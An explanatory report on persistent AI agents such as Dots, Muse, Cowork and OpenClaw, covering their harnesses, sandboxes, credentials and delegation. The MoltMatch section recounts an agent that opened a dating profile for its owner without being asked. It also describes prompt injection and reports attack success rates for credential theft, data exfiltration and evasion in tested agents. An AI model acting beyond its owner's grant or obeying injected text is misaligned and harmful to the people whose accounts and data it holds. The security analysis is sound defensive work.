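# Persistent AI agents with their own workspace and screen access: delegation, oversight and security

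## What a persistent agent is and how it works

A persistent agent is an AI agent that keeps running, with its files and memory, between conversations and while its user is away. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act (send an email, edit a file, fill in a form) as well as write replies. Companies began selling persistent agents to the general public in 2026. Meta's is called Muse and OpenAI's are called Dots. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own machines.

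OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. A chatbot could have explained price matching, but only if the owner had asked. To act without being asked, the agent had to be running when the price fell, and it needed a browser, some record of the purchase and a way to act on the shop's website.

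### Four properties

A chatbot runs when somebody sends it a message and stops when it has answered. The owner of a persistent agent gives it a goal, and the agent can keep working on it between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. It may also find work that nobody assigned. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it. The drawback is that much of the work happens while nobody is watching.

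The agent also has a computer. A language model by itself only produces text. OpenAI said it gave developers a hosted computer for its models so that the models could run services, request data from other programs, produce spreadsheets and store intermediate files. An agent's workspace is the computer, account or folder set aside for it, with the files, browser and sign-ins it can use there. Muse's workspace is a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Sheasha (2026), an engineer and vice-president at Meta, describes it as a Linux system with a browser and enough power to compile code and run several subagents (helper agents that each do part of a job). Dots also have cloud computers, which their owners can open at any time to see what is happening.

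Products differ in where the agent runs and how it reaches the user's computer. OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can run its sessions in the cloud, but it can reach local files or the screen only when the desktop app is open and connected. A dot can also connect to a user's computer. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) reports that he gave his dot access to a Mac and found that it could connect to only one at a time.

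Borrowing a machine is useful to an agent largely because of computer use, which means operating ordinary software by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. This lets the agent work in programs that software cannot access any other way. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* includes the examples of an internal company dashboard and a specialised tool that only one team uses.

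Finally, the agent works in tools that people share. Owners can reach their dots in Slack and Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat services, and hand a project begun in ChatGPT to a team in Slack without a new briefing. Riley reports that inside OpenAI, agents start investigating as soon as someone posts a bug in Slack. Companies can also add their own agents to Slack channels, where, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, the agents answer a team's questions and act through connections to other systems. In a chatbot conversation, one person gives the instructions and reads the answers. In a channel, many people write and read, so the agent needs some way to identify its principals, the people or organisations whose instructions it is meant to follow. The owner is a principal, a colleague in the channel may be one for some purposes but not others, and a stranger whose email the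 agent reads is not one.

Each property existed before the products did. The ChatGPT agent that MacRumors (2025) covered in July 2025 already worked on its own virtual computer, and ChatGPT Work, a later OpenAI feature, could spend hours on one assignment. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Dots extended ChatGPT Work with continuous background monitoring and a single thread of context across several channels.

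### One cycle of work

A persistent agent runs all day through its harness, the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and enforces rules. The harness calls the model only when there is something to decide. OpenClaw documents its harness in detail, so it is a good example to follow through a full turn. Suppose an owner has asked an agent to keep a sales presentation up to date.

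A persistent agent starts work when an event or a timer wakes it. In ChatGPT, a new message in a Slack channel, such as a colleague's post with a revised figure, can start a task if the Slack app has joined the channel. Users can narrow the trigger by channel, sender or thread. According to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*, direct messages, reactions, edits and deletions don't start tasks, so a colleague who corrects the figure by editing an old message won't start the agent. OpenClaw wakes its agent on a timer, every 30 minutes in most set-ups, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The owner can leave a short checklist in the workspace for the agent to go through each time.

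Next the harness assembles everything the model will see. The programming-education site freeCodeCamp calls this step the most consequential engineering decision in any such system, because the model has no access to its own history or capabilities unless the harness puts them in the package. The package holds:

- standing instructions;
- the agent's skills, which are installable folders of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular kinds of task;
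- background files from the workspace, which can include memory files, the notes an agent stores and reads again in later sessions;
- the conversation so far, and the new message.

Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, and the model loses any details the summary leaves out unless the agent looks them up again.

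The model then writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the details to run it with, such as "read these cells of this spreadsheet". The request has no effect until the harness carries it out, and the harness can refuse. In OpenClaw, for example, developers can attach code that inspects each tool call before it runs, and if that code blocks a call, no lower-priority code can lift the block. The harness adds the result to the package and calls the model again. The result is text or, in computer use, a screenshot. The presentation might take a dozen rounds of reading the spreadsheet, opening the slides, changing a number and checking how the page looks, until the model writes a reply instead of another tool call.

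The harness saves the transcript and waits for the next event. OpenClaw handles one run at a time in each session so that two runs cannot scramble the same history. By default, it aborts a run after 48 hours. The model can also answer with a reserved phrase that the harness filters out, so an agent can start, read through an inbox and stop without sending its owner a message.

Prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, also enters at the assembly step. An attacker places text in something the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This can happen because the owner's instructions, the colleague's Slack message and the contents of any web page all reach the model in one package, and the model has to determine which parts to obey. Sheasha assumes that people will sometimes attack an agent like Muse through the data it reads, however strong the model. If an agent follows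 the injected text, it may make a tool call rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would.

### Connector calls and clicks

Some tool calls go through a connector, a link that lets the agent read from or act in an outside service such as email or a calendar. Cowork tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither works. Anthropic chose this order for speed and reliability. Pulling messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while navigating Slack on screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

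The difference comes from how many steps can fail. A connector call specifies an operation and its details, and the service returns the data or an error message. To do the same through the screen, the model has to read a screenshot, find the right button, and give a position to click. It then needs another screenshot to check whether the click worked. A pop-up window or a slow-loading page can disrupt any of these steps, and a failed step may look much like a successful one.

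A connector returns what the request asked for, but a screenshot contains whatever is visible on the screen, including other people's personal data and unrelated documents, so Anthropic tells users to close sensitive files first. Clicks can also have side effects. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. Anthropic says that computer use has no sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, between Claude and the user's applications. It relies instead on permission for each app, a list of blocked apps and scans for prompt injection, and warns that these safeguards are imperfect.

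Connectors carry risks too. A single call is narrow, but a mail connector may open years of correspondence that would never have appeared on a screen, and it works fast enough to go through a lot of it. The accounts an agent can use matter at least as much as whether it works through a connector or the screen. Clicks made through Cowork's Chrome extension can do much more than the same clicks in its built-in browser because, as Anthropic explains, the extension works with the accounts the user is already signed in to, while the built-in browser does not touch the user's tabs or logins.

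### How the products arrived

Screen-operating agents came first, and they were not very good. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that CUA, its agent that clicks and types, completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test on ordinary desktop software, while people completed 72.4%. These scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

The persistence came from OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. After two months of name changes, it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. People talk to it through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and it can use whichever company's model they choose. By 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use, but that was a lot of interest for a three-month-old program. By then Steinberger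 had announced that he was joining OpenAI and leaving the project to a foundation.

The larger companies released desktop agents that spring. On 17 March Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people direct Cowork on their Mac from a phone. Perplexity and Meta released desktop agents within the same two weeks, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Cowork Dispatch*. Cowork also gained computer use, which Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported was first available as a research preview for paying individuals on macOS. The feature has since come to Windows and remains in beta.

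Meta released Muse in the US on 8 September 2026. Most uses are free, and heavier users can subscribe. The team behind Muse had been using it since early 2026, giving it their inboxes and calendars and letting it run unattended, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work out as planned". *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a research preview of its own always-on assistant, Claude Duet, on 21 October.

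OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September and opened them to its $20 subscribers on 2 December. The terms changed a good deal in between:

| ChatGPT plan | At launch, 29 September 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plus ($20 a month) | No | Yes, worldwide |
| Pro ($100 a month) | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland | Yes, those regions included |
| Business Standard | No | Yes |
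| Business Premium | Yes, in all regions where ChatGPT operates | Yes |
| Enterprise | Beta, off until an administrator enabled it | On by default |

So individual subscribers in Europe lacked access at launch, while firms there on Business Premium already had it. Cost seems to have been the main limit on how many people could use Dots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a small release would show how people used them. The December expansion followed a move to cheaper models. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the launch model on harder everyday tasks, by an OpenAI measure.

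### What access allows

Ortiz writes that with the December release, dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and Plus subscribers in the US can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. These powers let agents finish many errands that would otherwise stop at the login page or the checkout, but they also let a confused or hijacked agent do more damage. Anthropic advises people not to let computer use into banking, healthcare or government apps, where much of people's routine paperwork is done.

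The standard approach in computer security is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. These products partly follow it. Voorhees's dot started with only its own virtual machine and asked for each additional tool when a task required it. OpenAI makes a dot's connections to its owner's apps read-only when the dot looks for ways to help unprompted. But least privilege depends on there being a current task, and much of the appeal of a persistent agent is that it can notice things before anyone has given it one. To catch an unexpected rise in the internet bill, another of OpenAI's examples, the agent must already be able to read the bills. Anyone who misleads the agent can then try to use that access.

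## The agent's computer and what separates it from everything else

How much damage a misled agent can do depends partly on the computer it works on. If the agent runs as an ordinary program on its owner's laptop, it can open whatever the owner can open. Developers can instead give it its own computer or account and decide which files and sign-ins it can use. Published designs put this boundary in quite different places.

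| Design | What enters | What the agent can reach | Where sign-ins and secrets are | What survives a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud virtual machine (Dots) | Owner's messages, web pages, data from connected apps | Its own computer and the connected apps, plus a Mac if the owner allows it | Logins in a password manager, cookies in a browser on OpenAI's computers | Memories, and sign-ins that have not expired |
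| Cloud virtual machine (Muse) | Owner's messages, web pages, data from connectors | Its own part of the machine, and outside services through a checker | On the virtual machine, outside the agent's part of it | The owner's files, data and credentials |
| Virtual machine on the user's Mac (Claude Cowork) | Tasks from desktop or phone, approved folders, permitted websites | The virtual machine and approved folders, plus the real desktop with computer use | In the user's own Chrome, if the agent uses it | Work in approved folders, and logs on the Mac |
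| Separate Windows account (agent workspace) | Owner's requests, files, data from connectors | Shared apps and folders, and six of the owner's folders with consent | The owner's browser sign-ins stay in the owner's account | Changes to the owner's files |
| Program with the owner's access (OpenClaw) | Messages from chat apps, web pages | Whatever the owner's account can reach | On the owner's computer | Settings, sessions, conversations and logs |

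### A cloud computer for each agent

A dot's browser runs in the cloud along with the rest of its computer. Voorhees (2026) tried the cloud browser in August, when it was part of ChatGPT Work, and explains in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* that it has no access to the user's open tabs, cookies, browsing history or saved passwords. After signing in to two sites in the cloud browser on his iPhone, he could also use them from his Mac, because the sign-ins were on OpenAI's computer.

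This arrangement protects the owner's laptop fairly well. If a dot downloads and runs a malicious program, the program runs in a data centre. The exception is the optional connection to a Mac, which the owner has to grant from that Mac and which works only while the ChatGPT app is open there. Once connected, the dot can use the Mac as well as its own machine, so the separation between the two then gives little protection.

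Meta adds a second layer of isolation inside the cloud machine. Sheasha calls the result "two isolated security domains on one box". Muse's harness, the owner's files and every tool Muse runs are in a container, a closed-off part of the system with its own files and network connection. The agent can act as root, the Linux administrator account, inside the container, but the same identity has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Root in the container also lacks some of its usual powers, such as inspecting any other running program or reconfiguring the machine's network.

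Meta keeps the real credentials and the safety services outside the container because the agent inside it reads web pages and emails that anyone could have written. One of those services uses separate models to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. If a malicious page causes Muse to search its files for passwords, the search won't find the real credentials because it only covers the container. Muse can still request the use of a credential, but Sentinel, Meta's checker for interactions with the outside world, must first approve the request.

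Muse sends some of the owner's data out of the private virtual machine to run the model and to report on how the system is working. Sheasha describes this data as limited.

### A virtual machine on the user's own computer

Claude Cowork can run the virtual machine on the user's Mac instead. The security firm Pluto Security examined the Mac version by reading its logs and program files and opening the virtual machine's disk, and found a small Linux system with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory. The app erases the session disk each time the virtual machine starts, so nothing an agent leaves there carries over to a later session. Work that needs to last is saved in folders on the Mac, and the user has to approve each folder before it appears inside the virtual machine. In one session, the agent asked for folder access five times.

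An agent that can read private files is much more dangerous if it can also send them anywhere, so Cowork heavily restricts network access. Programs inside the virtual machine cannot open network connections themselves. They have to use a proxy, a relay on the Mac that allows traffic only to listed sites. When the researchers had the agent fetch a page from an unlisted site, the relay blocked the request. The relay decrypts only the traffic to Anthropic's own service. For GitHub and other listed sites, it checks the address and passes the encrypted contents along unread, so it can't check whether that data should be leaving.

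There is less protection inside the virtual machine. The main background program runs as root with the usual hardening options turned off, and the firewall has no rules. A helper program may add restrictions, but the researchers couldn't work out what it did. Still, a hijacked program could reach little there beyond the agents' sessions and the approved folders. Muse has more need of protection inside its virtual machine, because its owner's credentials are on the same machine as the agent.

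Anthropic can also remotely change what Cowork can do. The virtual machine stored 174 settings that Anthropic controls from its servers, and during the research one of them turned on computer use without an app update. This lets Anthropic turn off a faulty feature quickly, but a company that reviews Cowork one week can't assume that the same features will be enabled the next week.

### A separate account in Windows

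Windows has long kept people who share a computer apart by giving each of them an account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes doing the same for agents. Each agent works from its own account in a separate Windows session, with its own desktop, while the owner carries on using the PC. Microsoft chose this over a full virtual machine because it uses less memory and processing power for everyday work. As of December 2025, the feature was a preview and off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and this enabled it for everyone who used the device.

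The agent can request access to six of the owner's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. By default Windows asks the owner each time, but the owner can choose to always or never allow access for each agent. Each choice applies to all six folders, so someone who wants help with one spreadsheet may also expose years of photographs. Cowork is better in this respect because it requests single folders. Windows does exclude the rest of the owner's profile, where browsers such as Chrome keep their cookies. The agent can also use any app installed for all users, and any folder open to everyone with an account on the machine.

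Separate accounts make it easier to work out afterwards who did what. One of Microsoft's security goals is that people should be able to observe an agent's actions and tell them apart from the user's. The separate accounts also cause a known bug in the preview. When owners try to shut down the PC, Windows may warn them that someone else is still using it, because the agent has its own account.

### A program with its owner's access

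OpenClaw runs under the owner's account and isn't isolated from the rest of the machine unless the owner sets that up. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how every message goes through the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine.

1. The gateway receives a message from Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord or a web page and puts it into a standard format.
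2. It checks whether the sender has access, and picks the agent and session that should handle the message.
3. The agent's harness runs its usual cycle of model and tool calls. The tools include a browser and system commands.
4. OpenClaw sends the answer back and saves the session, the conversation and the logs on the local disk.

The access check in the second step matters a great deal in OpenClaw because the commands in the third step run with the owner's permissions, and the saved files from the fourth step are on the same computer. In Muse or Cowork, an agent that receives a hostile message is still running inside a container or virtual machine. The advantage of keeping everything local is that the owner can inspect the records, and they don't depend on an outside company.

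People can run this kind of agent more safely. OpenAI itself runs persistent agents like OpenClaw, with a sandbox, trusted control services and an identity for the agent. Setting this up takes more skill than installing a program on a laptop, and many people drawn to a free personal agent don't have a security team.

### Why the real desktop is different

A sandbox works because there are only a few ways out of it, and software can check each one. In Cowork, files enter through approved folders and web traffic leaves through the relay. Computer use on the user's desktop bypasses both. The user's email program, for example, runs on the Mac itself with the user's permissions and network connection, so when Claude clicks a button in it, none of the resulting traffic goes through the relay.

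With Cowork's Chrome extension, an agent can open a page in the user's Chrome even if the relay blocks it for the virtual machine, because the relay's restrictions don't apply to Chrome. The agent can also use the accounts the user is signed in to and run code on any page it has open. It keeps its tabs in a separate group, which makes its work easier to see, but they share a browser profile with all the other tabs.

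Anthropic is open about this, and the Chrome extension is optional. When someone sends a task from a phone, Anthropic limits the agent's permission to use the computer to 30 minutes at a time. The limit helps if the owner forgets about the task, although an agent can do a lot on a signed-in desktop in half an hour.

Agents can use a screen without crossing this boundary. Windows gives the agent its own desktop and restricts its view of the user's, while Dots and Muse have browsers on their cloud machines. But such an agent starts without the user's open documents and signed-in sites, which are often why someone wanted it to use the desktop.

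### Passwords, cookies and accounts

An agent on an isolated computer still has to sign in to accounts. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that OpenAI's documentation for its cloud browser ruled out accepting credentials or using password managers until OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026. The user types the username and password into the form, which passes them to the browser without showing them to the model. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing. Voorhees got mixed results. Some sites blocked the login, and he sometimes couldn't take over when prompted because the browser had frozen.

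On 2 December, dots gained a quicker way to sign in to websites. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, explains that a dot can ask to use a login from ChatGPT's own password manager, a 1Password vault or the password manager on the owner's phone. With 1Password, the owner checks the site's address and approves the login, and the model never sees the password. 1Password advertises the same arrangement for Muse and Claude, with a waiting list. OpenAI warns that these protections don't cover passwords pasted into the chat or left in a document.

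Hiding the password from the model means that an attacker who takes control of the agent cannot make the model repeat it, and so cannot try it on the owner's other accounts. But after a login, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to show that it is signed in. Whoever directs the browser can then use the account without the password. Once the owner approves a login, a dot stays signed in on later visits until the session expires.

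Isolation does little to protect the accounts an agent is signed in to. A virtual machine can stop an agent from reading a laptop's disk, but the owner's email is on the provider's servers, which will delete or forward messages for any browser with a valid cookie, even one on a well-isolated computer. Muse's credential store has the same limitation. The agent can't copy the key, but it can ask the system to use it, and a request to forward an email looks much the same whether the owner or an attacker prompted it.

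Protecting the account itself requires limiting what a signed-in agent may do. OpenAI requires owners to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Owners can also sign a dot out of one or all sites by clearing cookies in the cloud browser's settings.

Employers can also give the agent its own accounts. Riley reports that OpenAI has previewed specialist agents with their own identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices. An attacker who hijacks an invoice agent gets access to the invoice system but not to an employee's whole mailbox. This is harder for individuals, because many personal accounts have one login that opens everything.

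### Boundaries that failed

Before launch, Meta strengthened Muse using lessons from staff use, simulated attacks and a private bug-bounty programme, which paid outside researchers to report flaws. It opened the programme to everyone on 8 September. Rewards go up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. One flaw reported for a bounty could have given an attacker access to a Muse user's virtual machine, which holds the user's files and credentials. In the same month, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta fixed. The app runs on the owner's Mac, outside the cloud machine, so even a perfect container around the cloud machine couldn't protect against a flaw in the app.

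Pluto Security's criticisms of Cowork mostly concern the data it leaves on the user's Mac. Cowork stops helper agents from reading one another's transcripts and wipes the session disk. When a user deletes a session, it also removes the screenshots, but the researchers found 3.5 MB of records from helper agents still on the Mac, including complete histories of their tool calls. Other logs held the user's messages in plain text, and any program on the Mac could read the log files the researchers examined. This exposure is probably a bigger practical problem than the missing firewall rules.

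The logs also don't record whether an instruction came from the desktop or through Dispatch from a phone. If an agent deleted the wrong folder, the owner couldn't use the logs to rule out that someone else had used the phone. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that phones "effectively become remote controls for desktop resources". Pluto Security reported several other security issues to Anthropic and withheld the details while the two worked through disclosure. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass and a Claude Dispatch Flaw* (2026) separately reports that a browser extension could control Claude's desktop app through Dispatch.

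OpenClaw's problem is more basic, since much of the separation is optional. The technology news site The Register criticised OpenClaw 2.0 for its shared sessions, unencrypted secrets and optional sandbox. These weaknesses make one another worse. People who share a session may also share what earlier users put into it. Any program with the owner's access can read unencrypted secrets, and without a sandbox that includes the agent.

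### Tests of six OpenClaw-type agents

Several Chinese companies sell versions of OpenClaw, and Wang and colleagues tested five of them alongside the original in April 2026. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories, which follow the usual course of a break-in from looking around to stealing data and disrupting work. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. All six agents showed substantial weaknesses, and the researchers judged them considerably riskier than the same models used on their own.

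| Agent | Supplier and form | Some of the attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Open source, runs locally | Looking around: 71% with GPT-5.4 Mini |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI, desktop app | Gaining administrator powers: 70%; obtaining attack tools and resources: 71% |
| QClaw | Tencent, controlled through WeChat | Getting credentials: 86%; sending data out: 80% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI, cloud or local | Moving to other machines: 67%; obtaining attack tools and resources: 57% |
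| MaxClaw | MiniMax, cloud | Looking around: 50% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine, cloud | Running malicious commands: 58%; evading defences: 36% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because the agents used different models and the rates come from different categories. Across all six, the most common weakness was gathering information by listing accounts, finding machines on a network or locating sensitive files, with an average attack success rate above 65%. Some of this is hard to prevent, because the agent may need to run the same commands when its owner asks why the printer has stopped working. Later steps, such as sending data out, succeeded less often on average but became easier once the agent had revealed this information.

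The most useful comparisons change either the model or the harness and keep the other the same. With OpenClaw as the harness, attacks aimed at sending data out succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini and 20% with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the model matters. With Kimi K2.5 as the model, attacks aimed at moving to other machines succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw. The researchers attribute this difference to KimiClaw's harness, which links more tools together, continues for more steps and places fewer limits on what runs.

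The paper gives enough figures to compare the effects of the model and the harness in one category, obtaining attack tools and resources. OpenClaw scored 0% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 14% with Kimi K2.5, while KimiClaw scored 57% with Kimi K2.5. Changing the harness made about three times as much difference as changing the model.

These percentages are based on few cases. With 205 cases in 13 categories, the average category has about 16, and one success in seven cases would produce the 14%. The gap in moving to other machines is more reliable, at roughly one success in twelve against eight in twelve. Differences in the computer and network around each agent could explain part of that gap, but it is hard to attribute all of it to chance. KimiClaw did worse even though its web interface blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms. This filter checks incoming messages, but most of the danger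 comes from what the harness lets the agent do afterwards.

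## Handing work to an agent: goals, authority and limits

Delegating to an agent means giving it a goal and the authority to act on it. A container or virtual machine limits which files the agent can reach, but when delegating, the owner must still decide what the agent should do and which of the owner's powers it should use. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that delegating is more than splitting a job into steps, because whoever delegates also hands over authority and responsibility. They propose a design but report no experiments, so their paper is more useful for identifying the choices than for showing which ones work.

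### Four ways to hand over work

| Pattern | Who decides the next step | When the agent consults a person | How the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | The agent, once the user has started it | For logins and consequential actions | The agent delivers the result |
| Standing responsibility | The agent, each time an event or timer wakes it | At the check-ins and approvals the user has set | The user pauses or cancels it |
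| Unprompted research and suggestions | The agent, which also picks the subject | Before it acts on what it found | The user accepts, declines or ignores the suggestion |
| Lead agent with helpers | The lead agent divides the work, and each helper decides the steps in its part | When a part fails badly or needs more authority | The lead agent checks and combines the parts |

People first gave agents single tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the example of planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. MacRumors reported at the time that OpenAI had designed the agent to ask permission before "actions of consequence", and that users could stop it at any point. Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users started every task, but that agents should eventually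 do things without being asked.

Dots take on what OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls "ongoing responsibility". For instance, a dot can watch several websites for apartments that suit its owner. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes a more regular version, in which ChatGPT operates the user's computer as part of a scheduled task. Ongoing responsibilities are hard to end. After finding a good apartment, the agent keeps searching unless it knows that its owner has signed a lease, and it keeps its access until someone cancels the job.

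Shared agents are harder to stop. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. If the person who set up an agent to write a weekly report changes jobs, someone else has to know the agent exists before they can stop it.

When an agent works unprompted, it chooses what to work on as well as how, and the owner's main decision is whether to let it act on what it finds. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell is glad to have an AI look for a better internet deal but sees a big difference between that and letting it sign up with a new provider. Research and action can be hard to separate, though. Getting a quote may mean giving a provider the owner's address, which some owners would also want to approve.

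A lead agent passes parts of a job to helpers, as Muse does with its subagents. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish narrow assignments with strict specifications from open-ended ones, where the helper can set its own sub-goals and may delegate again. They recommend that the lead agent keep dividing the work until it can check each result, for example by running tests on code. If a part fails, the lead agent can reassign it when the effects are reversible, but should stop or bring in a person when the part is critical and irreversible. The system's owner may see very little of the work, because the lead agent judges most of it.

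### Separating the goal from the authority

A single instruction to an agent often both sets a goal and grants authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of booking a holiday. The user could paste a credit card number into the chat and tell the agent to keep to a budget. The agent could then spend whatever the card allows, and only its own reliability would keep it within the budget. The paper proposes instead that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. The goal is the same in both cases, but the agent has much less authority in the second.

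South and colleagues divide limits on authority into two kinds. Task scoping limits what an agent may do, such as drafting a financial report, while resource scoping limits which files, tools and services it may use. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because resources can be listed. Tasks are harder to list, so people tend to describe them in plain language, and a model may interpret "private emails" differently from the person who wrote it. South and colleagues therefore want systems to rely primarily on resource limits, with plain-language instructions as additional guidance. An agent misled by a web page still can't edit a folder it has no access to.

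Few people want to write access rules, so South and colleagues suggest having a model draft them. A user might write that the agent can use the folders for Project Alpha but not the financial ones. The model would turn this into a precise list of permitted and forbidden folders for the user to correct and approve. South and colleagues left testing this step to future work, and they acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation. I expect users to review the longest lists least carefully.

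OpenAI already separates goals from authority to some extent. Owners give dots goals and separately define what the dots can do on their own. In company workspaces, OpenAI also separates who can use a connected app from when ChatGPT asks before using it.

### The MoltMatch case

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report, he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. Without direction from Luo, the agent opened a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

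Luo had asked the agent to join platforms, so it arguably followed his instruction when it joined MoltMatch, a dating site. The instruction's scope was too broad, because it let the agent create accounts in his name almost anywhere. The agent treated a dating site like a forum for bots, although a dating profile describes a real person to strangers, who may reply. A careful agent would have asked Luo first, and a list of permitted sites would have made asking unnecessary.

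Isolating the agent's computer would not have prevented this, because opening an account on a public website requires no private files and looks like ordinary browsing. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that agents on the dating site could only swipe, match, message and tip. But these limits apply only once a profile exists. Under the proposal by South and colleagues, a site could also require an authorisation signed by the agent's owner. That would have stopped Luo's agent if he had authorised only particular sites, but not if he had signed a permission to join "other platforms".

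AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent. She had no agent, and Chun thought a person had probably linked one to a fake X account impersonating her. Clearer instructions from the agent's owner wouldn't prevent this, because the owner was probably the one deceiving people.

### Keeping a launch schedule current

A product manager might connect an agent to a calendar, a shared document and a team channel, and ask it to keep the launch schedule current. The job needs fairly little access, but the manager may well grant much more. Tomašev and colleagues criticise MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, because it gives callers full use of a tool and has no built-in way to restrict them, for example to reading only. Products can add their own limits, but it is simplest to connect a whole account.

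| Place | Access the job needs | Access a whole-account connection gives |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read and edit the launch events | Read and edit everything the manager can, including private appointments |
| Shared document | Read and edit one file | Read and edit every file the manager can |
| Team channel | Read new messages in one channel | Read every channel and private conversation the manager is in, and post in the manager's name |

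Even with the narrower access, the agent has a lot to decide. On Tuesday a designer writes in the channel that the launch will "probably slip to the 21st". The calendar has the 14th and the document has the 16th. The manager's instruction leaves these questions open:

- Does "probably" count as a change, or should the agent wait for confirmation?
- Which date is right when the calendar and the document disagree?
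- If the launch moves, should the press briefing and staff training move with it?
- Can the agent send new invitations, including to customers?
- Should it announce the change in the channel?
- Does the job end on launch day or after the follow-up work?

Whether a designer can change the date at all depends on whose instructions the agent should follow in a shared channel.

Some mistakes in these decisions are much harder to undo than others. If the agent puts the wrong date in the document, someone can change it back. If it moves the calendar event, the calendar may email everyone invited, and the agent can't retrieve those emails. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues would put stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email outside the organisation, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

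The manager could improve the instruction by stating the goal and the authority separately. The goal might be for the calendar and document to match the latest date the launch manager has confirmed. The authority might let the agent edit one file and the internal launch events, but require approval for events with outside guests and prohibit posting in the channel. It might also expire the day after launch. The calendar and document services can enforce some of these limits, such as the restriction to one file. They can't verify whether the launch manager confirmed the date, so an agent with narrow access can still enter the wrong date in the file it is allowed to edit.

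### Acting as the user or for the user

When the agent moves the launch event, the calendar service has to check whose authority the agent is using. Many services handle this with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people let one app use their data in another. The app receives a token that grants limited rights, so the person doesn't have to share a password. The token can keep working while the person is offline, which makes it well suited to persistent agents.

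Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how software can trade one token for another, and they distinguish between impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets some of the user's rights and the service can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, in the standard's narrower sense of the word, the agent keeps its own identity and the service can see that it is acting for the user. An exchange for the launch agent would go like this:

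1. The agent's software sends an authorisation server a subject token, which represents the manager. To request delegation, it also sends an actor token, which represents the agent.
2. It names the service it wants to use (the calendar) and the scope, meaning the rights it wants there.
3. The server checks the tokens. The subject token can include a "may_act" field that identifies who is allowed to act for the manager.
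4. The server issues a new token. The subject field, "sub", identifies the manager, and the actor field, "act", identifies the agent.

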